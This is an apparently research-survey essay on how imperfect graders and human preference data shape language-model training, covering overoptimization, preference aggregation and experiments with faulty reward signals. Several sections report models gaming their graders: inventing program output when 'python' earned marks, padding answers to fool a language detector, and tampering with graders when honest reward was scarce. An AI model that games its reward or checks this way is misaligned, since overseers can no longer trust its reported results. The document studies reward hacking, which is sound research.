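### When higher scores mean worse work

Optimising a policy against an imperfect grader often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three answers.

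| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The grader looks excellent at first, because its scores correlate at about 0.88 with true quality. The initial push (probability times advantage) is about 19 times as strong for the good answer as for the bad one. Training therefore mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and average quality rises from 0.74. Once the mediocre answers are almost gone, the policy drifts towards the bad answer, whose proxy reward is slightly higher than the good answer's. If training continues long enough, quality falls to 0.4.

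Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the source of truth. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. With the second method, the gold score followed

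R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 when d was 2, then fall back to its starting level when d reached 4. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which delayed and softened the decline.

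The decline is evidence against random noise as the main cause. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then always rises with the proxy reward. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected true reward rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward.

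The downturn must therefore have another cause, unless the noise has a more extreme distribution. Gao and colleagues think that optimisation mostly led to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and that rules such as "longer is better" stop working on such responses. They didn't test this explanation directly, but their labels contained no random errors, since the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as better.

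Random errors in labels can also become systematic. Once a reward model learns from a mistaken label, it may repeat the mistake on similar responses, and grading more attempts won't average it out. Collecting more labels should help, though slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. The highest true reward that optimisation could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship still fit well when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

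In the simplest version of Aouad and colleagues' theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the upper limit on improvement by only about 38%. The theory also implies that the distance developers let the policy move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern by selecting or reweighting existing responses, but have not yet tested it by training a policy.

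Removing a known bias may not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in performance with methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' gold labels are correct by definition, so better reward models and more data can keep bringing the learned reward closer to the truth. Human labels, however, can differ from what the designer wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the people it fooled would have rewarded the same behavior.

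## The view that disagreement about values cannot be trained away

A developer can correct a biased grader by checking its scores against the true reward, but some tasks may not have one. For example, a Malaysian user might ask a chatbot whether the country should keep its legal privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples). *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Faster, cheaper and more careful grading would measure this split more precisely, but the developer still wouldn't know which answer to reward.

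People who consider disagreement about values the worst difficulty argue that better feedback can't fix it, because there is no single correct target for the policy to learn. RLHF still trains the policy toward a particular target, and theorists have worked out which one.

### One reward for many raters

A reward model gives each response a single score, r. The standard choice model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

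1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. It pools everyone's choices, so if raters split 57 to 43, the model treats them as one person who finds the decision close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user".

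Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their average probability of being preferred to the other responses, known in voting theory as the *Borda count*.

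The ranking learned from feedback matches the ranking by average benefit to the raters if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response, as would be expected if noise only slowed learning. The two rankings can differ when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but very harmful to the few who need the money.

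Suppose 60% of raters prefer response B by 3 units and 40% prefer response A by 10. B's supporters choose B about 95% of the time, and A's supporters almost never do, so B wins 0.6 × 95% ≈ 57% of comparisons. Averaged across all raters, A is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units, yet the reward model scores B about 0.3 higher.

The choice model's probabilities level off near 100%, so they don't reflect how strongly A's supporters prefer A. Even if they preferred it by 100 units, B would still win 57% of comparisons. More data only makes B more likely to come out ahead, which happens in about 91% of samples of 100 comparisons and in practically every sample of 1,000.

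Adding a third response can also reverse the Borda count's ranking of A and B, even if nobody changes their opinion of either. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses B, A, C, the other 40% rank them A, C, B, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. B beats A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained only on A and B would score B higher. With C included, A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. B wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model now scores A higher. B's supporters could reverse this by falsely ranking A last, which would cut A's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

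Whether the reward model is wrong to prefer B in the 57% example depends on what it is supposed to measure. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would see no mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If a developer does want the highest average benefit, comparisons may not be enough. The paper proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could recover it if one unit meant the same amount of benefit to every rater. So some of the loss comes from the form of the feedback, and a developer could reduce it by asking raters a different kind of question.

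### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a quantity called *distortion*. They assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, then divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited comparisons. If a method's distortion is 5, it might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

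In their model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a user prefers one response to another, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A high β means choices follow utilities closely. The 57% example fits this model with β = 10 and all preferences divided by 10. A's average utility is then 0.40 and B's is 0.18, so choosing B gives a ratio of about 2.2.

The table gives the bounds for large β. The last column covers training that must keep the policy within a set distance of its starting point.

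| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The minimum of β/2 applies when there are many possible responses. At β = 10 it is about 5, as in the following example. About 4.8% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 95.2% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special response, and the second group slightly favors the others, so the special response wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs. No method can identify the special response from this data, although its average utility is five times that of any other.

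If each user made several comparisons, a method could detect that the same few people kept choosing the same response. But the minimum still applies to methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely or never pick a response that loses to every other one.

Nash learning trains a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. Its worst-case distortion is the lowest possible under these conditions, but it also chooses B when the only options are the two responses in the 57% example.

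RLHF's reward model has to fit all comparisons with one set of scores. When raters disagree, there may be no set that fits, and training then sacrifices accuracy on the pairs of responses it sees least often. RLHF therefore does worse when the policy can't move far from its starting point. If the policy can reach only those responses, it has to choose between them using the least accurate scores. The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the policy initially produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two match.

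### Inferring values from behaviour

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters choose according to their values, apart from random errors. People also make systematic errors, so a developer has to decide which choices express a value and which are errors.

A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense, or she may want money and overestimate her chances. She could even want to lose money and have chosen a fairly sensible way to do it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that for any behaviour and any set of values, some *planner* (a rule that turns a person's values into actions) produces that behaviour from those values. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

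Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in this case the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the woman has no values and happens to act as she does, or that she values exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake. Both are simpler than a realistic account of her hopes and biases. An account in which she has the opposite values and always acts against them is also about as complex as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, since the complexity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it down.

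Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to add *normative assumptions*, such as a view of what counts as a mistake. They don't think this is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they already share many such assumptions.

The assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can distort what a system learns. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that when a system infers a reward from human demonstrations with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in its model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

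They also prove a more encouraging result. If the probability of each action depends on the reward in a suitably smooth way (technically, if it is strongly log-concave), the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2 / c) · D

D is the average KL divergence between how people act and how the model assumes they act, and c measures how sharply the evidence favours one reward over others. If c is 1 and D is 0.05, the limit is 0.1. Halving D halves the limit, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so collecting more of them cannot replace a better account of human error. In experiments with simple navigation tasks and a lunar-landing game, small modelling errors led to small reward errors, including with data from real people.

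### Telling disagreement from error

The simplest reply to this view is that much apparent disagreement about values is ordinary error. Suppose B wins 60% of comparisons with A. Perhaps 60% of raters always choose B and 40% always choose A, or perhaps every rater chooses B 60% of the time. One answer from each rater can't distinguish these cases, but asking each rater the same question twice can. In the first case, every rater repeats their answer. In the second, only about 52% do (0.6² + 0.4²).

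Ghafouri and colleagues recommend running such tests before trying to combine opinions. They suggest discarding or discounting a rater's answers when the rater gives wildly different scores to the same routine greeting, because the rater probably has no opinion about it. If rewording a question changes the answer, the rater may be forming a preference on the spot, and the developer should improve the question. Only stable preferences call for methods that represent different values. Removing the least consistent raters shifted average harm ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the choice of raters can matter a great deal. But repeat tests can miss differences in how raters understand "helpful", because each rater may still answer consistently.

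Some researchers go further and model all disagreement as error. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that each response has one true label, good or bad, and that raters sometimes reverse it, at a rate that differs between responses. They estimate these rates from a small set of trusted labels and correct for them. In one of their examples, one response offers practical help and another offers empathy. Pan and colleagues accept that both are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important, but their method still requires one true verdict.

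The correction replaces each observed label r (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

where μ and ν are the estimated false negative and false positive rates for that response, and the divisor is its J. Suppose 60% of raters approve a response and the trusted labels imply that it is good, so that μ is 0.4, and let ν be 0. Each approval then counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and each rejection as 0, for an average of 1. If the 40% were careless, the correction has repaired the data. If they wanted empathy, it has erased their view, and whoever supplied the trusted labels has decided the question for everyone.

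The opposite mistake is to attribute disagreement to values when it may be due to chance. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable. Each question had three answers, all judged by the same three people. On 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. A reward model that picks a single winner would discard the others. But the raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had the same result. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence of differing values.

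The raters' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded answers made sense from a particular local or cultural perspective. Some of these disagreements may not require choosing one answer. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A chatbot can explain both dates.

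### Keeping the spread of opinion

Another reply is to train reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. They tested these models on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the models which standard each rater had used. In a model that predicted a mean and a variance, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower percentage showed that the combined data mixed two standards.

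Using the spread can also make a policy more cautious. One test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each paired with a safe and a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases. A model that predicted a full distribution of scores for each response, and judged the response by the bottom 1% of that distribution, did so in 13.4%. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

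A mean and a variance can't distinguish a divided public from a mildly uncertain one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore used a model that can predict several separate peaks, and found that it predicted more peaks when human raters disagreed more.

The developer must still choose how to use a more detailed distribution. In the 57% example, A gives 40% of people 10 units and everyone else nothing, while B gives 60% of people 3 units and everyone else nothing. A has the higher mean and B has the higher median, but they tie if the developer considers only the people who benefit least. Reward models of this kind make the choice explicit and let the developer decline to choose when opinion is badly split.

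### Rubrics and the criteria they leave out

Developers can also write down what they value. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. People can inspect and debate a rubric more easily than a reward model's scores.

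But a policy can satisfy the rubric and still get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader. The strong grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria, so it made relatively few mistakes in applying the rubric.

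After medical training with the strong grader, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

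The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for things to include and one against false claims, each worth 10 points. An answer that adds three required topics and one false claim gains 30 points and loses 10, even if the grader applies every criterion perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down slightly from 51.6%.

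Better grading helped, as overall quality on medical questions declined less than half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one. But even a strong grader can't apply a criterion that nobody wrote. The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and the language models they used to judge overall quality may favor certain lengths and styles. They also haven't tested whether changing the weights would fix the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which incomplete rubrics did only gradual damage, while reversing the criteria cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

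*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding random rubric criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This may reduce gaming of the rubric's criteria, but it doesn't add any that the rubric lacks.

Few doctors would defend the false claims in the trained model's answers, so most could agree on a better rubric. A rubric for the question about Bumiputera privileges would be harder to write, because someone would have to decide how many points to give for defending the privileges and how many for opposing them.

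## Does the rate of a grader's errors or their pattern decide the outcome?

If the noise view is right, the rate of a grader's errors decides the outcome, and a developer can measure the grader's J and know roughly how training will go. If the systematic-error view is right, the pattern of errors decides it, so two graders with the same J can have opposite effects, and the one that makes fewer mistakes may do more harm. Several teams have trained language models with graders whose errors they chose or corrected, so the two views can be tested.

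### One type of error at a time

Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the researchers could add one type of error to the training grades and still track the true reward. Before training, the models got roughly one sum in five right. Each run lasted 500 updates, and no sum was repeated. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

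| Error in the training grades | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
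| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the noise view predicts, although one of the OLMo runs was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped. The systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid the format the grader rejected, after which it marked their correct answers as correct.

Systematic false positives were much worse. When the grader accepted near misses, the models soon learned to get close to the true value, and by about the 50th update the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer. Almost all the answers in a group then got the same grade, which left the models little to learn from, so training stalled.

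The two trigger words had different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. With "Certainly", a typical answer opened with the word and then worked through the sum correctly. With "python", the model wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The grader accepted answers like this, so training made them more common, and the models lost the ability to add.

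These outcomes were stable across three repeats, and a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

### Which triggers spread

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger, calculated from the true grades:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the attempts y in Sₜ

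Sₜ is the set of attempts containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage a perfect grader would give. Suppose one of four answers is right, so its true advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong answer's is about −0.6. If a phrase appears in the right answer and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in this group is about +0.6. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in better answers.

The team then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the phrases show the range of results.

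| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases in the top and bottom rows have nearly the same conditional advantage but had very different effects. "Reason step by" was common from the start because it comes from the prompt, and it destroyed the model's skill: the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and died out, doing almost no damage. The two phrases that accompany good work both spread, and accuracy plateaued because the grader no longer rejected answers.

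Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as damage following the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency, but the four phrases don't fit that pattern. The product is −0.008 for the phrase that did the least harm, −0.017 for the one that did the most, and positive for the two that did a moderate amount. It seems safer to consider a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage separately.

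It is a little surprising that a harmful trigger ever dies out, because in the example with methods A and B, the policy would eventually have switched to B however rarely it used B at first. But method A could never earn more than 0.60 there, so B's 0.72 was always an improvement. In the arithmetic experiments, a right answer earns full marks with or without the phrase, and accuracy can climb to about 90%. By the time the model could have found the phrase, using it may have added too little reward.

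If that is right, loopholes are most dangerous on tasks where honest success is rare. Gupta and Joshi describe a study consistent with this, in which policies that could tamper with their own grader did so most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

A policy must also be able to produce the trigger before the grader's error can do harm. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and the faulty grader did no harm.

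### Fewer errors, more harm

The near-miss grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value. Egashira and colleagues halved this range, so that the grader accepted only wrong answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. This change meant that it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but both models did worse with it, especially OLMo.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model whose arithmetic is unreliable is most likely to land in this range if it aims for 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the best target is 105, so the grader encourages the model to aim too high.

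An extremely high error rate can also be fairly harmless. In another test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, and at the start nearly all the right answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to pad its answers with repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual. A model can't get around the errors this way if the grader rejects every answer on some subject, whatever its form, because the model then has nothing to learn from on that subject.

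For a given pattern of errors, the rate still matters. When "python" earned undeserved marks only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models ignored the word and learned almost normally. This matches the A/B example, where a bias redirects learning only if it outweighs the real difference in quality. So a developer who can't remove a loophole may be able to keep models from learning to exploit it by making it work less reliably.

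Using a reliable grader for some of the updates can also help. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect grader on every second update, but one update in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. This is probably because the faulty grader gives everything full marks at a plateau, so its updates teach nothing and don't interfere with the reliable ones. During a collapse, the faulty updates undo what the reliable ones teach.

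These results all come from simple sums and errors that the researchers invented. Real graders may have several faults at once, and these may depend on the question as well as the answer.

### Reversed verdicts

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models tolerate bad grades. Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions as with accurate ones. It trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72%. Training failed when the verdicts were reversed on 50% of questions, because the grades then contained no information.

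J is only 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are reversed, so the result strongly supports Rad and colleagues' theory. But the theory doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to their earlier training. They think Qwen had already acquired most of its reasoning ability, so this training only had to bring it out.

One experiment tested this idea by not checking answers at all. The model earned 0.025 points for each of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", up to one point. Accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 70.21%, then declined because the model began revisiting its reasoning so often that it ran out of space before giving an answer.

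This phrase reward is about as systematic as an error can be, and its effect resembles those of the trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments. Rewarding the phrases helps at first, because they accompany good reasoning, but later the model produces them only because they are rewarded. The experiment also makes the result with reversed verdicts harder to interpret. If a model can gain 65 points without anyone checking its answers, a gain of 67 points with many wrong checks is weak evidence about how accurate checks need to be.

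On open-ended questions, where people had compared pairs of answers, the reward model's accuracy mattered more. Lv and colleagues trained the same model with reward models that agreed with people 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. The policy trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%.

Plesner and colleagues found a similar tolerance in coding when they reversed up to 30% of groups. The best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. They point out that they drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the experiments do not represent a grader that makes the same errors every time.

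Their paper also tests a more realistic grader, a language model judge that predicts whether each program would pass the tests instead of running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, not far below the 90.0% it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4% early in training, then fell while the judge's grades continued to rise.

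Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing tests, but the smaller one was more likely to approve failing ones. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, random errors do not easily explain a grade that rises while the true score falls.

Gupta and Joshi report collapses with other model judges. In one study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the policy found worthless answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on such answers prevented the collapses, but a new search soon found more worthless answers that the retrained judge accepted.

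### Answer keys that are wrong every time

A mistake in an answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up. Some earlier experiments had suggested that such mistakes hardly matter either, since a model trained on supposedly 100% incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) checked those incorrect answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

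The checking program had marked some correct answers as wrong. Of the first 20 inspected, 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the program hadn't recognised an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge and manual inspection removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on what was left. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were.

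The wrong answers came from the same model's mistakes, so the key rewarded errors the model was already inclined to make. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training methods with half the answers wrong. None beat the standard method by more than two points on every benchmark, even though one had been given the true error rate. Correcting for an error rate in this way assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but here it accepts one particular wrong answer every time.

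On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that bad answers will then take over. That may well happen on those questions, but the model didn't collapse on new problems, probably because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't help with the next. Writing "python", in contrast, earned full marks on every sum.

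Replacing the answers with random ones, such as an arbitrary number between 1 and 1,000, was far more destructive, leaving the model between 6.7 and 27.8 points below where it started. Models can tolerate random noise that reverses a minority of verdicts because most of the information remains, whereas a random key contains no information about which answers are correct. A random key can also produce very large updates. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match the key, the group method gives it an advantage of +3.9, so chance matches may largely drive training.

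Zhu and Kang tested the effect of real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. They corrected the errors and trained five models on each version of the data. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. This is better evidence of what happens in practice than the mathematics experiments, because the errors were natural and the models, which ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters, came from several developers.

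The same pattern of error can affect different models differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with mistakes the model was prone to, using the most frequent wrong answer among 96 sampled responses to each problem. Qwen models again did better, improving on new problems even when almost the whole answer key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems.

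### Gains from random rewards

If a model's existing skill matters this much, it might improve even when its rewards are meaningless. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in this way. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by one of the researchers in Interconnects, lists gains of more than 15 points from several kinds of broken reward.

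J is zero for a random reward, so training on one should not tend to improve a model. Llama and OLMo models behaved more as expected, gaining little or getting worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. Researchers have offered three explanations.

The first concerns how the training method keeps updates small. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, often a fifth. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2% in one round, but a token at 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but the limit holds back the rises of rare tokens more than those of common ones. On balance, the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen, this includes reasoning in a style like computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

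*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for the second explanation, that problems from the MATH-500 test were in Qwen's earlier training data, so almost any further training could help it recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On newly made calculations, which can't have been in Qwen's training data, correct rewards produced large gains and random ones produced small, unstable gains or none.

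The third explanation is that strong models benefit whether or not they have seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study which calculates that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and which also finds gains in other model families. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the gains depend on how well the model already suits the task. In its experiments, random rewards helped models on some logic tasks they were already good at, which memorising mathematics problems can't explain.

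The dispute is unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. It still makes robustness results on older benchmarks less convincing. Lv and colleagues tested a close relative of the model in question on MATH-500, so the same cause may explain some of the tolerance they observed. Zhu and Kang's results are less vulnerable to this problem because their tests included competitions held after the model's release.

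### Leaky tests that did no measurable harm

There is also a case against the systematic-error view. Many test suites for computer programs are "leaky", meaning that they let certain wrong programs pass. The same wrong programs pass every time, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined whether this happens with MBPP, a popular set of basic Python problems.

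Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests, about three per problem, and another with a set of about 105 extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same. The models were all copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and each group had five runs of 400 updates. He registered his main hypotheses and the margin for a meaningful difference before collecting the data.

The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 problems that neither group had trained on, the models trained with leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and with 95% confidence the loss was no more than about 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% were definitely wrong and had therefore earned undeserved rewards. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a mistake in the extra tests.

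These wrong programs did not become more common during training, even when training ran twice as long. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the problem where the most wrong programs passed, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, which suggests the model had not settled on a trick. Two other small models gave similar results.

A trigger word such as "Certainly" or "python" works on every question, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next. A missing test rewards a specific mistake on one problem, but that mistake earns no reward on others. Systematic errors may therefore need to reward the same behavior across questions before they can redirect what the model learns.

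Zhang's result has limits, though. Training raised accuracy on the new Python problems by less than three points with either set of tests, so there wasn't much improvement to lose. On new problems whose own tests were leaky, the models trained with leaky tests fell 1.6 points behind, but that gap depended heavily on a few problems. A larger model or a longer training run might also find a shortcut that works on many problems.

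Developers can at least identify, before training, which problems are likely to reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed only the original tests. The ranking of problems by this count correlated at 0.80 with the share of rewards that later went to wrong programs.

### Fitting the results together

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their October 2026 survey that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once errors are separated by type. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to produce lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit, such as wrong answer keys and leaky tests, either gradually reduce accuracy or do no measurable harm. On this account, the claims that an imperfect grader is good enough and that noisy data is destructive are both right,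 because they are about different errors.

Collapses also occurred with graders that had no faults that researchers had added. In one study, a small policy's accuracy on primary-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when its only source of reward was a model that scores reasoning step by step. In another, even a fixed program for checking logic puzzles gave scores that diverged from the true reward after about 250 updates. The policies had learned to list the right labels without working out the rule behind them.

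Pattern does not make rate irrelevant. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, varied three things separately while training a small model on arithmetic:

- the total amount of error
- the balance between false positives and false negatives
- how closely the grades followed the model's own favourite answer

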